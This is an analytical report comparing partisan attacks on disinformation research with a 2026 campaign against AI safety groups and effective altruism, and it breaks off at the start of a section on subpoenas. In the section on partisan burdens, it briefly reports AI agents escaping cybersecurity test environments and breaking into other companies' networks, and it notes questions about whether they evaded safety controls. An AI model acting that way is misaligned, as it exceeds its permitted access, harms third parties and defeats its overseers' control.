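Przemyslaw Grabowicz of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, another scholar who replied, was less sure. He said that since platforms had moved to notes written by users, nobody knew whether the platforms moderated one side more than the other.

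### When ordinary users do the judging

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examines whether bias among professional fact-checkers explains that imbalance. It looks at X's Community Notes, where users propose corrections to posts and other users vote on whether they help. A "bridging algorithm" publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other both rate it helpful. Professional fact-checkers play no part, so if their bias had caused the imbalance, it should have disappeared, but Republicans were still flagged more often.

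The researchers took all 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that described a post as misleading and for which they could assign the poster to a party. They assigned parties based on which accounts each poster followed, using two methods and a language model to settle disagreements between them.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
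| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Share of all notes rated helpful | 30% | 70% |

Republicans thus had 2.3 times as many posts corrected. The imbalance was largest for health, where they wrote 82% of the corrected posts, and smallest for the economy, at 64%.

Biased users could still have distorted this, so the authors compared the notes that users proposed with those that were published. The share of notes on Republican posts grew between the first row of the table and the last. If Democrats dominated Community Notes and targeted their opponents, that share should have shrunk, because they would propose many weak notes on Republican posts and a mixed group of raters would reject them. The rating process also screened out notes on Democratic posts. Users proposed 1,011 notes on President Biden's posts, and only 13 were rated helpful.

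Republicans might also have had more posts corrected because they posted more. To check, the authors drew a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the". Democrats had written more of them than Republicans, even after Musk bought the company. This answers the objection about the number of posts, but a sample of all posts can't show who makes more checkable political claims, and a group that makes more of those will attract more notes even if it is no less accurate. The difference in how often notes succeeded is therefore better evidence than the 2.3 figure.

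A later study, *Request a Note* (2025), supports the same conclusion. Among posts for which users had requested a note, Republicans' posts were more likely than Democrats' to receive one, but posts about politics or science were less likely to receive one than posts on other subjects. In MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, Rand explains that partisan disagreement can keep a helpful note from appearing. Community Notes therefore has the best claim to be neutral, but it does the least about the political subjects that caused the backlash.

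Given this finding, appointing better judges is unlikely to end the grievance. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg gave up professional fact-checking, saying it was biased against Republicans, but the users who replaced the fact-checkers on X still correct Republicans more often than Democrats. A fair process can't remove a difference in outcomes that comes from a difference in behaviour, and explaining that difference will do little to reassure a party whose supporters keep losing accounts.

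Republican voters were less hostile than their leaders, but popular support did not protect the field. MIT Sloan reports that in a 2023 survey of thousands of Americans by Rand and colleagues, 80% said that platforms should try to reduce the spread of harmful misinformation, including 93% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans. The partisan gap was large, but most Republicans still agreed with most Democrats.

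### Who decides what is misleading

All of these studies need some definition of misinformation, and experts don't share one. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* reports the answers of 150 academics who study the subject, gathered between December 2022 and January 2023. The most popular definition was "false and misleading information", which 43% chose. Another 30% would count such information only if the person who spread it did so unintentionally, and 11% would count only what was false. Psychologists took a much broader view than political scientists:

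| Would count as misinformation | Psychologists | Political scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 72% | 36% |
| Hyper-partisan headlines | 64% | 23% |
| Clickbait headlines | 54% | 22% |

Different disciplines can reasonably use a word differently, but this becomes a problem when someone acts on it. The survey warned that governments could exploit a vague definition to silence opponents. Even so, 80% of the experts supported content moderation, 73% supported removing prominent spreaders of misinformation from platforms, and 63% supported removing misinformation itself.

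In *Demographics appendix for "A survey of expert views on misinformation"*, Altay, Berriche and colleagues (2023) report that 126 experts placed themselves left of centre, 15 in the centre and seven slightly to the right. None chose "fairly" or "very" right-wing. These figures would not reassure a Republican senator, although they don't describe American researchers in particular, since only 43 of the experts worked in the United States.

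A researcher's politics don't make a finding wrong, and the ratings by Republicans in Mosleh's study are the kind of check that a lopsided field needs. Politics may have more influence on earlier choices that no panel of raters reviews, such as which falsehoods are worth studying and when a misleading headline counts as misinformation. Researchers in a field with almost no conservatives are badly placed to notice when one of those choices looks partisan to outsiders.

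The origin of COVID-19 became the critics' favourite example of experts who were too sure of themselves. Fox Business' *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* recounts that in February 2021 Facebook said it would remove posts making that claim, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies that it said had debunked it. Facebook lifted the ban in May, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of Covid-19" and consultation with public health experts, according to AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021).

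Facebook didn't say that the claim was true, and university researchers hadn't written the rule. But for about three months Facebook had removed posts that took one side of an open question, citing expert opinion. A company needs to be much more certain to remove a post than to label it, because readers can still see a labeled claim and follow the argument.

Brian Martin, who writes about science and society, thinks the mistake is broader than one wrong judgment. In *What's wrong with misinformation?* (2026), he examined several studies of COVID misinformation and found that the researchers assumed they knew the truth. None of them considered who gets to decide what counts as misinformation, or whether a view with that label might be a reasonable alternative. A National Academies committee had run into the same problem. It began by defining misinformation in science as whatever counters the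 scientific consensus, and its chair, Kasisomayajula Viswanath of Harvard, told the Pulitzer Center that "the consensus can turn out to be wrong, too". The committee later changed its definition.

The best reply is that uncertainty about some questions doesn't mean uncertainty about all of them. Alexandros Efstratiou of the University of Washington described one test of this to Jackson. He and his colleagues gathered scientific papers on COVID-19 and worked out what most of them concluded about vaccines, measures such as masks, and the danger of the disease. Those conclusions matched what the main health institutions were saying at the time, and they barely changed when the team kept only peer-reviewed papers. On Twitter, papers critical of the vaccines circulated at about ten times their share of the literature. These findings support the experts on vaccines, but they don't support the ban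 on discussing where the virus came from.

### How much of it people see

Critics also say the field exaggerated the danger. *Misleading panic over misinformation*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the alarm to earlier moral panics. Scholars inside the field have argued this more carefully. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the behavioural research and blamed journalists, politicians and some prominent academics for three mistaken beliefs: that people see a great deal of false content, that algorithms push it on them, and that social media is a main cause of wider problems such as polarisation.

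Much of their case is about measuring exposure to misinformation as a share of the total. Before the 2016 election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a number that newspapers often repeated, but those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Around the same election, 490 websites listed as untrustworthy accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites, and 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious sites. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

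In the largest experiment on algorithms that Budak and colleagues cite, some Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with the usual feed. Budak and colleagues conclude that demand matters more than recommendation, and that people who see a lot of extreme material have mostly gone looking for it.

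Low average exposure also helps to explain the partisan imbalance. During the 2016 campaign, the fifth of Americans with the most conservative information diets made 62% of the visits to those 490 sites. When a small group that leans toward one side consumes most of the false material, almost any effective rule against that material will affect that side more.

The review acknowledges its limits. Most of the studies rated whole websites rather than individual articles, and few had data on what people saw inside mobile apps. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and its authors expect worse problems elsewhere. They asked platforms to keep working on the problem, concentrating on the small groups who see the most, and to give researchers more data.

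Other researchers thought this view too relaxed. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, argue that misinformation does affect important beliefs and behaviour, and that it is common enough to matter "if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw, in *Misinformed about misinformation* (2024), also trace the disagreement to definitions. Researchers who count only false claims from clickbait sites find a much smaller problem than those who also count hyper-partisan material from mainstream outlets. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* argues that it is a false dichotomy to treat misinformation as either a cause or just a symptom of social problems, because different kinds may behave differently.

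Each of these replies is reasonable on its own, but they conflict with the field's defence against charges of bias. Mosleh, Renault and Rand can show that the judging was fair because they use narrow measures, such as websites that Republicans also distrust or notes that people on both sides find helpful, while Ecker and colleagues can show that the problem is big partly because they use broad ones. A researcher who claims both that misinformation is everywhere and that nobody could reasonably dispute the label is probably using two definitions. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw warn that researchers invite suspicion about their motives if they won't say what they count as misleading and why.

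### Whether AI safety burdens one party

Most AI safety work has no comparable partisan imbalance. METR and Apollo Research test models, and when a result is bad, a company may lose time or sales, but no group of voters loses social media accounts. A rule that applies only to the most capable models does fall unevenly, but on the few companies that can build them.

So far the complaints about unfairness have mostly been about companies rather than parties. According to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI and crypto czar, says that companies such as Anthropic talk about safety so that regulation will hurt their competitors. The dispute could still turn partisan if people start to associate the companies with parties. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded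 with a jibe about "defective altruism". A safety rule that suited Anthropic would now look political to some Republicans, whatever its merits.

Futrelle reports that in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, talked about the need to "pace" AI development and chip stocks fell, President Trump called AI risk a hoax and alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres. A slowdown would hurt whichever party held the White House during a boom in AI investment, so this burden falls on the party in office more than on either party in particular. It is still just as dangerous for people in AI safety while Trump is president.

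Republican and Democratic voters started out with similar views on AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, rather than more excited or equally both. In a Gallup survey the same year, about 80% of Americans, including large majorities in both parties, chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly over developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules.

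Neither question is more than weak evidence of support for what evaluators do. People asked about "AI in daily life" are more likely to think of schoolwork and customer service than of an agent that escapes from a test. Gallup asked about AI safety and data security together, and hardly anybody opposes data security. Both polls also predate Trump's attack. Opposition to vaccines shifted towards one party over several years, and views on AI safety could also split by party now that a president has told his supporters the danger is invented.

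Congress has shown a similar mixture. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have kept states from enforcing their own AI laws. The vote was bipartisan, but senators had many reasons for it, including child protection and states' rights, so it wasn't a vote for AI safety as such.

Letters to the companies have been more partisan. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments during cybersecurity tests and hacked into other companies' networks. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's reportedly got into three firms. On 10 August House Democrats wrote to each developer, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The letter to OpenAI, led by Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, had 29 signatures, and the letter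 to Anthropic had 22. The Democrats asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether the agents had evaded its safety controls, and asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since the breaches.

These are nonpartisan questions that an evaluator would ask, but all the signatories were Democrats. Republicans have asked similar questions elsewhere, as Senator Ted Budd did in his letter about CAISI. If oversight of AI developers becomes mainly a Democratic demand, evaluators will find it harder to persuade Republicans that their results are neutral, even if the tests don't change.

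### Election money and critics on the left

Political spending on AI regulation has not split neatly by party. Leading the Future, the industry-backed committee, set out to support candidates of both parties who favoured light regulation. On the other side of the regulation debate, two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched Public First in November 2025 and planned separate committees for Republican and Democratic candidates.

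Spending on politicians in both parties gives some in each a reason to defend safety rules. It also makes AI safety an election issue, and defeated candidates will remember who paid for the advertisements. If a defeated candidate believes that an evaluator's donors funded the campaign, the evaluator gains little from the spending having been bipartisan.

The left has its own objections to effective altruism. Futrelle, in *The Nation*, ridicules the administration's conspiracy theory and the idea of "far-left" Silicon Valley billionaires. But he also treats the movement as a creed of the technology elite, with excesses that go well beyond pessimism about AI. He says it began as an effort to refine the moral logic of charity and turned into something much stranger. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), in *The New Republic*, says that Silicon Valley's elite embraced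 the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

This helps the field by making it harder to present AI safety as a Democratic project, but being unpopular with both sides may also leave it with fewer defenders. A left-wing politician can dislike Trump's attack on effective altruism and still see no reason to defend a movement associated with billionaires.

### The evaluations closest to political speech

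Tests of political bias come closest to the judgements that got disinformation researchers into trouble, and they already matter in federal purchasing. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A developer whose model fails could lose government business. Here a Republican administration wants the tests, and Democrats may object to the results.

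Evaluators often test a model for bias by giving it matching requests from the left and the right, such as to argue for and against the same policy, and comparing how helpful the answers are. This works reasonably well for questions of value but badly for questions of fact, for the same reason that suspension totals don't show whether moderators are biased. If users on one side repeat more false claims about a subject, an accurate model will contradict them more often and look biased on a simple count. A model trained to contradict both sides equally would have to ignore some errors or invent others. An evaluator who reports only the count, without independently checking the claims, will repeat the mistake that Mosleh and his colleagues warned about.

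Tests of persuasion are somewhat safer. In a study published in 2025, researchers, including some at Britain's AI Security Institute, had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models and measured how far their opinions moved. They didn't have to decide which opinions were right to measure this, and a model that can shift votes should worry whichever party expects to lose them. But the researchers also scored the accuracy of what the models said, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. This result is important, but it required someone to decide which political claims were accurate. For that part of the work, evaluators would do well to copy the balanced panels of raters before anyone accuses them of bias.

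## How accusations of a hidden network were built and spread

Many Republicans already believed that platforms treated them unfairly. In 2022 and 2023 a small group of journalists, activists and members of Congress said the cause was a censorship system run jointly by federal agencies, universities and platforms. They called it the "censorship industrial complex". Most of the cooperation they described was real in some form, but they exaggerated its size and misjudged who directed it. Opponents of AI safety have since built a similar story from different material.

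### From a government board to a "complex"

The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, announced a Disinformation Governance Board on 27 April 2022. Critics began to call the board a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda office in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, before the department had explained what the board would do. The department then said the board would only coordinate work its agencies already did, such as countering the lies that smugglers tell migrants, and would have no power over what Americans said. Critics also circulated old posts and videos by the board's director, Nina Jankowicz, who had written a book about Russian disinformation, and strangers sent her threats. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it in August.

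The board never started work, so it censored nobody. But that June, Senators Josh Hawley and Chuck Grassley published internal papers from a whistleblower, including notes for a planned meeting with Twitter executives about "operationalizing public-private partnerships". So the department did want to work with platforms, and anyone who later learned about the Election Integrity Partnership already had a government office to suspect of being behind it.

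Elon Musk then let journalists including Matt Taibbi, Bari Weiss and Michael Shellenberger see Twitter's internal records, and in December 2022 they began to publish the Twitter Files. The first instalment covered Twitter's October 2020 decision to block links to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Later ones showed FBI staff regularly sending Twitter lists of accounts that might break its rules. Another showed that Twitter employees privately distrusted Hamilton 68, a dashboard that reporters often cited on Russian influence, because many of the accounts it tracked belonged to ordinary Americans. Its creators replied that journalists had misread the dashboard.

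The disclosures were significant, but only the chosen group could search the archive, so readers couldn't tell how typical a published email was or how often Twitter had refused government requests.

On 9 March 2023 Taibbi and Shellenberger testified to the House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, which Jim Jordan chaired. Shellenberger called his written testimony "The Censorship Industrial Complex", echoing President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex". He applied the phrase to officials who pressed companies to remove posts, academics who reported posts and agencies that paid for research. All of these existed, but calling them a complex implies that they served one purpose. People who accept that will treat evidence against one of them as evidence against the rest. For example, they will take an angry email from the White House to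 Facebook as proof of what a graduate student in Seattle was doing.

### The 22 million tweets

The most damaging number came from the researchers' own final report, *The Long Fuse*. After the 2020 election, the partnership counted the tweets it could connect to the rumours it had followed, to measure how far those rumours had spread.

| How the researchers found the tweets | Tweets and retweets |
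|---|---|
| From tweets listed in tickets | 5,888,771 |
| From other web addresses listed in tickets | 1,094,115 |
| From keyword searches | 14,914,478 |
| Total | 21,897,364 |

The total measured how far rumours had spread, as a health agency counts infections in people it hasn't treated. More than two-thirds of it came from keyword searches, which also pick up people who repeat a rumour to deny it.

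In 2022 Mike Benz, a former State Department official who runs the Foundation for Freedom Online, presented the figure as 22 million tweets labelled misinformation. He did not make clear whether the researchers or Twitter had labelled them. Shellenberger used Benz's figures in his testimony. On the same day Taibbi wrote on Twitter that the partnership had succeeded in getting nearly 22 million tweets labelled, which was a claim about what Twitter had done. Four months later, Judge Doughty wrote in his opinion in the Missouri case that the partnership's tickets and web addresses covered almost 22 million Twitter posts.

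Stanford had published a rebuttal within days of the hearing, and in April the television presenter Mehdi Hasan challenged Taibbi about his errors on air. Taibbi admitted that he had confused the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that relayed officials' complaints, with CISA, a federal agency. Doughty wrote his opinion later, so he either hadn't seen the corrections or wasn't persuaded by them.

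The partnership's list of reported addresses had 4,832 entries, so the accusation's figure of 22 million is a more than 4,500-fold exaggeration. The list arguably undercounts the tweets affected, because a platform that removes a popular tweet also removes its retweets. The table gives a rough upper limit. If Twitter had removed every tweet listed in a ticket, about 5.9 million tweets and retweets would have disappeared, just over a quarter of the number in the accusation. In practice, the partnership didn't send every ticket to a platform, and the platforms visibly acted on only about a third of the addresses.

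### What the accusers could document

Jordan's subcommittee published its report on the partnership on 6 November 2023, using tickets that Stanford had handed over. The messages in the report are better evidence than the inflated number, because they contradict the partnership's public claim that it did not recommend actions to platforms. *House Judiciary Chairman Jim Jordan Demands Stanford Turn Over Documents*, published by Public, a news site that Shellenberger founded, quotes some of the recommendations. One reads, "We recommend labeling all instances of the article being shared on Facebook". In another, the partnership asked Facebook, Reddit and Twitter to remove a post. In a third, it noted that a claim had circulated in pro-Trump groups and recommended that the platforms flag the posts as false or remove them.

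The public denial was therefore wrong, whether or not it was a deliberate lie, as Public claims. The recommendations also show that the partnership played a larger role than Starbird described. The mention of pro-Trump groups may have simply described where a rumour was spreading, but in the same message as a request to take the posts down, it was bound to look like targeting.

The Twitter Files had similarly embarrassed the Virality Project by revealing a message it sent to Twitter in 2021. In it, the project listed true stories of vaccine side effects among content that might discourage vaccination, while acknowledging that such content was not clearly misinformation.

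The accusers also had good evidence that the White House pressured platforms. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" over COVID-19 posts, including jokes, and by Public's account Google made a similar admission in 2025. But pressure that officials applied directly to Facebook isn't evidence for Jordan's accusation that the partnership helped to "launder government censorship requests". Public also exaggerates Zuckerberg's letter. It claims he confirmed that the FBI spread disinformation about Hunter Biden's laptop to his executives, but he wrote that the FBI had warned the company about a possible Russian operation and that the laptop story turned out not to be one.

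Renée DiResta, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, rejected the laundering charge. She told Chopra and Pigman (2024), in *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'*, that the committee had looked for "some sort of cabal" in which the government told researchers what to tell the platforms. She said that no such cabal had existed and that the committee found nothing to support the theory. Her denial covers orders from the government, which is the weakest part of the accusation, but not the complaint about the researchers' own recommendations.

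Trolls called DiResta "CIA Renee". She had held a student placement at the CIA many years earlier, and the nickname made that sound like a secret allegiance.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The campaign against AI safety began well before September 2026. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some AI safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. The next month, Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion effort by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

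Sacks had better evidence than the phrase suggests. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had spent years mapping organisations concerned with AI's dangers. She had found hundreds and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was top-down. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister". Both could be partly right, since organisations can depend on the same donor without taking the donor's instructions or talking to one another.

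The evidence that this money had changed public opinion was much thinner. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to show what a few American donors achieved. Adelstein added that people mostly worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which weren't the dangers the donors talked about. That answer was good in 2025 but is weaker now. Forlini reports that in a September 2026 *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. By then, though, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and the heads of AI companies had issued warnings, so the result has other plausible explanations besides the donors.

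Sacks made the story partisan in March 2026, when he wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign against online censorship, reported this and quoted its own vice president, Dan Schneider, as saying he now understood why the Biden administration had given grants to programmers to create algorithms "eliminating right-leaning media". Sacks's remark was not about the media, but Schneider linked the accusation against disinformation research to an AI company's hiring.

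In August, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2026) pointed out that employees of AI companies had pledged shares to philanthropy, and that well over $100 billion could become available once the companies went public. The article described effective altruism as a movement that asks Americans "to care less about America". Claims about the donors and the partisan link, and the charge of disloyalty, were therefore all circulating before most people had heard of Jacob Coxon.

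### September 2026

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because both companies were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

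Amodei also published an essay arguing for "pacing" the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk called for a slowdown too.

People who already suspected a campaign thought so much agreement in one week looked arranged. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested it was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the coming elections and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies. It also describes how President Trump took up the theme on 14 September. Trump grouped fears of AI with the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments, spoke of a "sick conspiracy" and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote in a post quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also phoned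 in to an *All-In* conference that day and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over."

Trump and Sacks agreed that there was a plot but not on what the plotters stood to gain. Trump asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. That is a fair question, and it is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt competitors.

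The same week, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The movement's politics made it a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left, and Forlini notes that some have argued for open borders. Critics could therefore attack the movement instead of arguing directly against safety rules, which most voters like.

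On 21 September Foundation for Freedom Online linked the new accusations to the old ones through Aviv Ovadya, an adviser to an OpenAI programme on public participation in setting AI's rules. In 2021 he had suggested to Facebook's Oversight Board options between restoring Trump's account and banning it, including a seven-day delay on posts and a comprehension test for people who wanted to read content that broke the rules. Ovadya's career is weak evidence that the people who sought to govern speech online are now taking over AI, although he did move from one field to the other and many people would find his proposals heavy-handed. The case against METR is more indirect. It rests on METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government, and the same standard would make a great many American universities part of the government.

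A memo attacking the movement began circulating in the White House that week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. In the memo, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for shrimp welfare. The adviser named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network and called the personal ties around him "The Anthropic knot". The memo also lists abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. It doesn't directly tie Amodei to any of them, but readers who see his name in the same document may still associate him with them.

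By November the news agency AFP was calling this "a White House memo" in the version of its report that eNCA published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The slip is far smaller than the one about 22 million tweets, but it also made a claim sound more official than it was.

The administration's actions did not always match its rhetoric. Anthropic was among the companies that signed Trump's accord on 29 September. According to Hashim and Irwin, by mid-October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on AI's risks and put Michael in charge of setting up ways to report incidents. Incident reporting is a standard AI safety measure, though Michael had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian.

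### Who amplified the attacks

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, tried to find out who was pushing the September campaign. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and published his findings in the newsletter Model Republic as *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). He sorted the accounts' posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had appeared before Coxon's resignation, but they became much more common straight after it.

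Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included Leading the Future and its funder Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and two other groups that oppose regulation. The White House had reposted the Defense Department's message. Johnston found that people with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily, among them the health commentator Mike Adams, as did a few critics on the left who think fears about AI are industry hype.

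The tweets are good evidence that people with a financial or political interest helped spread the campaign, but weaker evidence that anyone coordinated it. Searching for accounts that promote a set of arguments finds the loudest promoters, but it can't establish what share of all hostile posts came from the industry, or how many people would have written them anyway. The simultaneous rise is also weak evidence of coordination, because everyone was reacting to the same news. Supporters of AI safety also posted a lot that week, which Sacks took as a sign of a psyop.

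Johnston accepts that AI safety has many well-funded groups that deserve scepticism, but argues that the accusation of a coordinated campaign fits the accusers just as well. Johnston is right about the funding and the ties, but to show coordination, either side would need messages in which people agreed on what to say.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

On 29 October the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). The article claims to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It starts with the disclosure on 21 July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another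 AI bill. Both men had taken donations connected with Anthropic. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow down automated AI development.

Wang traced the ties of two nonprofits that had helped to organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He was also a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received money from Bankman-Fried's foundation. His colleague Steven Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First, which Anthropic largely funds. Encode's public list of donors includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

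These details show only that people with longstanding ties to effective altruism helped to organise an open letter and acted quickly when an alarming incident gave them an opportunity. Advocacy groups on every subject do this, and the letter's organisers had disclosed their role. Calling the campaign "premeditated" implies that they planned it before 21 July, which the sequence of dates can't show. Lieu's two-day turnaround may suggest that somebody had a draft ready, but congressional offices often do. Obernolte was amending an existing bill.

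Some of the links are also evidence against a plot. Before Guidelight, Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which Wang counts as a tie to effective altruism because of its founder. The institute exists to promote technological progress, so it would be an odd place to prepare a slowdown. Coxon's resignation doesn't fit well either, because he accused Anthropic, supposedly at the centre of the network, of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Someone sincere can still take part in a campaign, but it's hard to see what Anthropic gained from this one.

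### The same parts in both stories

| | Disinformation research | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Shared money | Federal grants to universities and nonprofits | Moskovitz, Tallinn and a few other donors |
| Personal ties | Stanford students who had interned at CISA | The Amodei family; former Biden staff at Anthropic |
| Named villain | Jankowicz, then DiResta | Dario Amodei |
| Archive | Twitter's internal emails; tickets that Congress obtained | Forum posts, donor lists and campaign finance records |

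Much of what the accusers say about AI safety's money and ties is true. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. An evaluator that takes money from the same circle of donors should expect people to ask about it.

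For these ties to amount to a hoax, the people involved would also have to disbelieve what they say. The available testimony suggests that they believe it. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately to the press but admit in private that they are afraid. If they had invented the danger, they would presumably sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but he had spent three years inside two of the companies and was attacking both.

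The funding doesn't point to a single group in control either. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a large grant in 2017. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has since helped fund Leading the Future, which suggests that the donors did not gain control of the industry.

### How the accused replied

Anthropic's leaders have mostly answered by denying the label. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, who helps shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models, said effective altruism was not a theme of the company, and Dario Amodei has insisted that he isn't a member, according to Curi and Caputo. These statements may well be true, since the movement has no membership list and many people drift away from it. But *Time* had found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and denying the label without addressing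 those ties invites a reporter to list them. The Election Integrity Partnership's experience suggests why this is risky. It could have defended its recommendations to platforms as advice that companies were free to ignore, but it denied making them, and so it looked as if it had something to hide.

Effective altruists have been more open. When Sacks made his charge in 2025, Open Philanthropy described its grants as "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and said leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about AI's risks. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and that it could explain itself better. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, because for many years much more of the money had gone to global health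 and development.

Sjir Hoeijmakers heads Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. He thought it was good that the movement had no leader, though he admitted to AFP that "sometimes the story doesn't get told." The lack of a leader makes it less plausible that the movement is centrally directed, but it also means nobody can speak for the whole movement when critics cast someone as its villain.

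AI safety's critics have so far worked mainly from public records. The most damaging evidence against disinformation researchers was in private messages, which became public because Twitter's new owner opened the company's files and a congressional committee could compel Stanford to hand over its files.

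## Subpoenas and official demands for documents

Congress, federal agencies, state attorneys general and the parties to a lawsuit can force a research group to hand over private messages. If the group belongs to a state university, so can anyone who files a records request. None of them first has to show that the group did anything wrong. House Republicans used this power against Stanford in 2023. In September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission said it planned to seek information from METR.

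### What a demand involves

| Type of demand | Who can make it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
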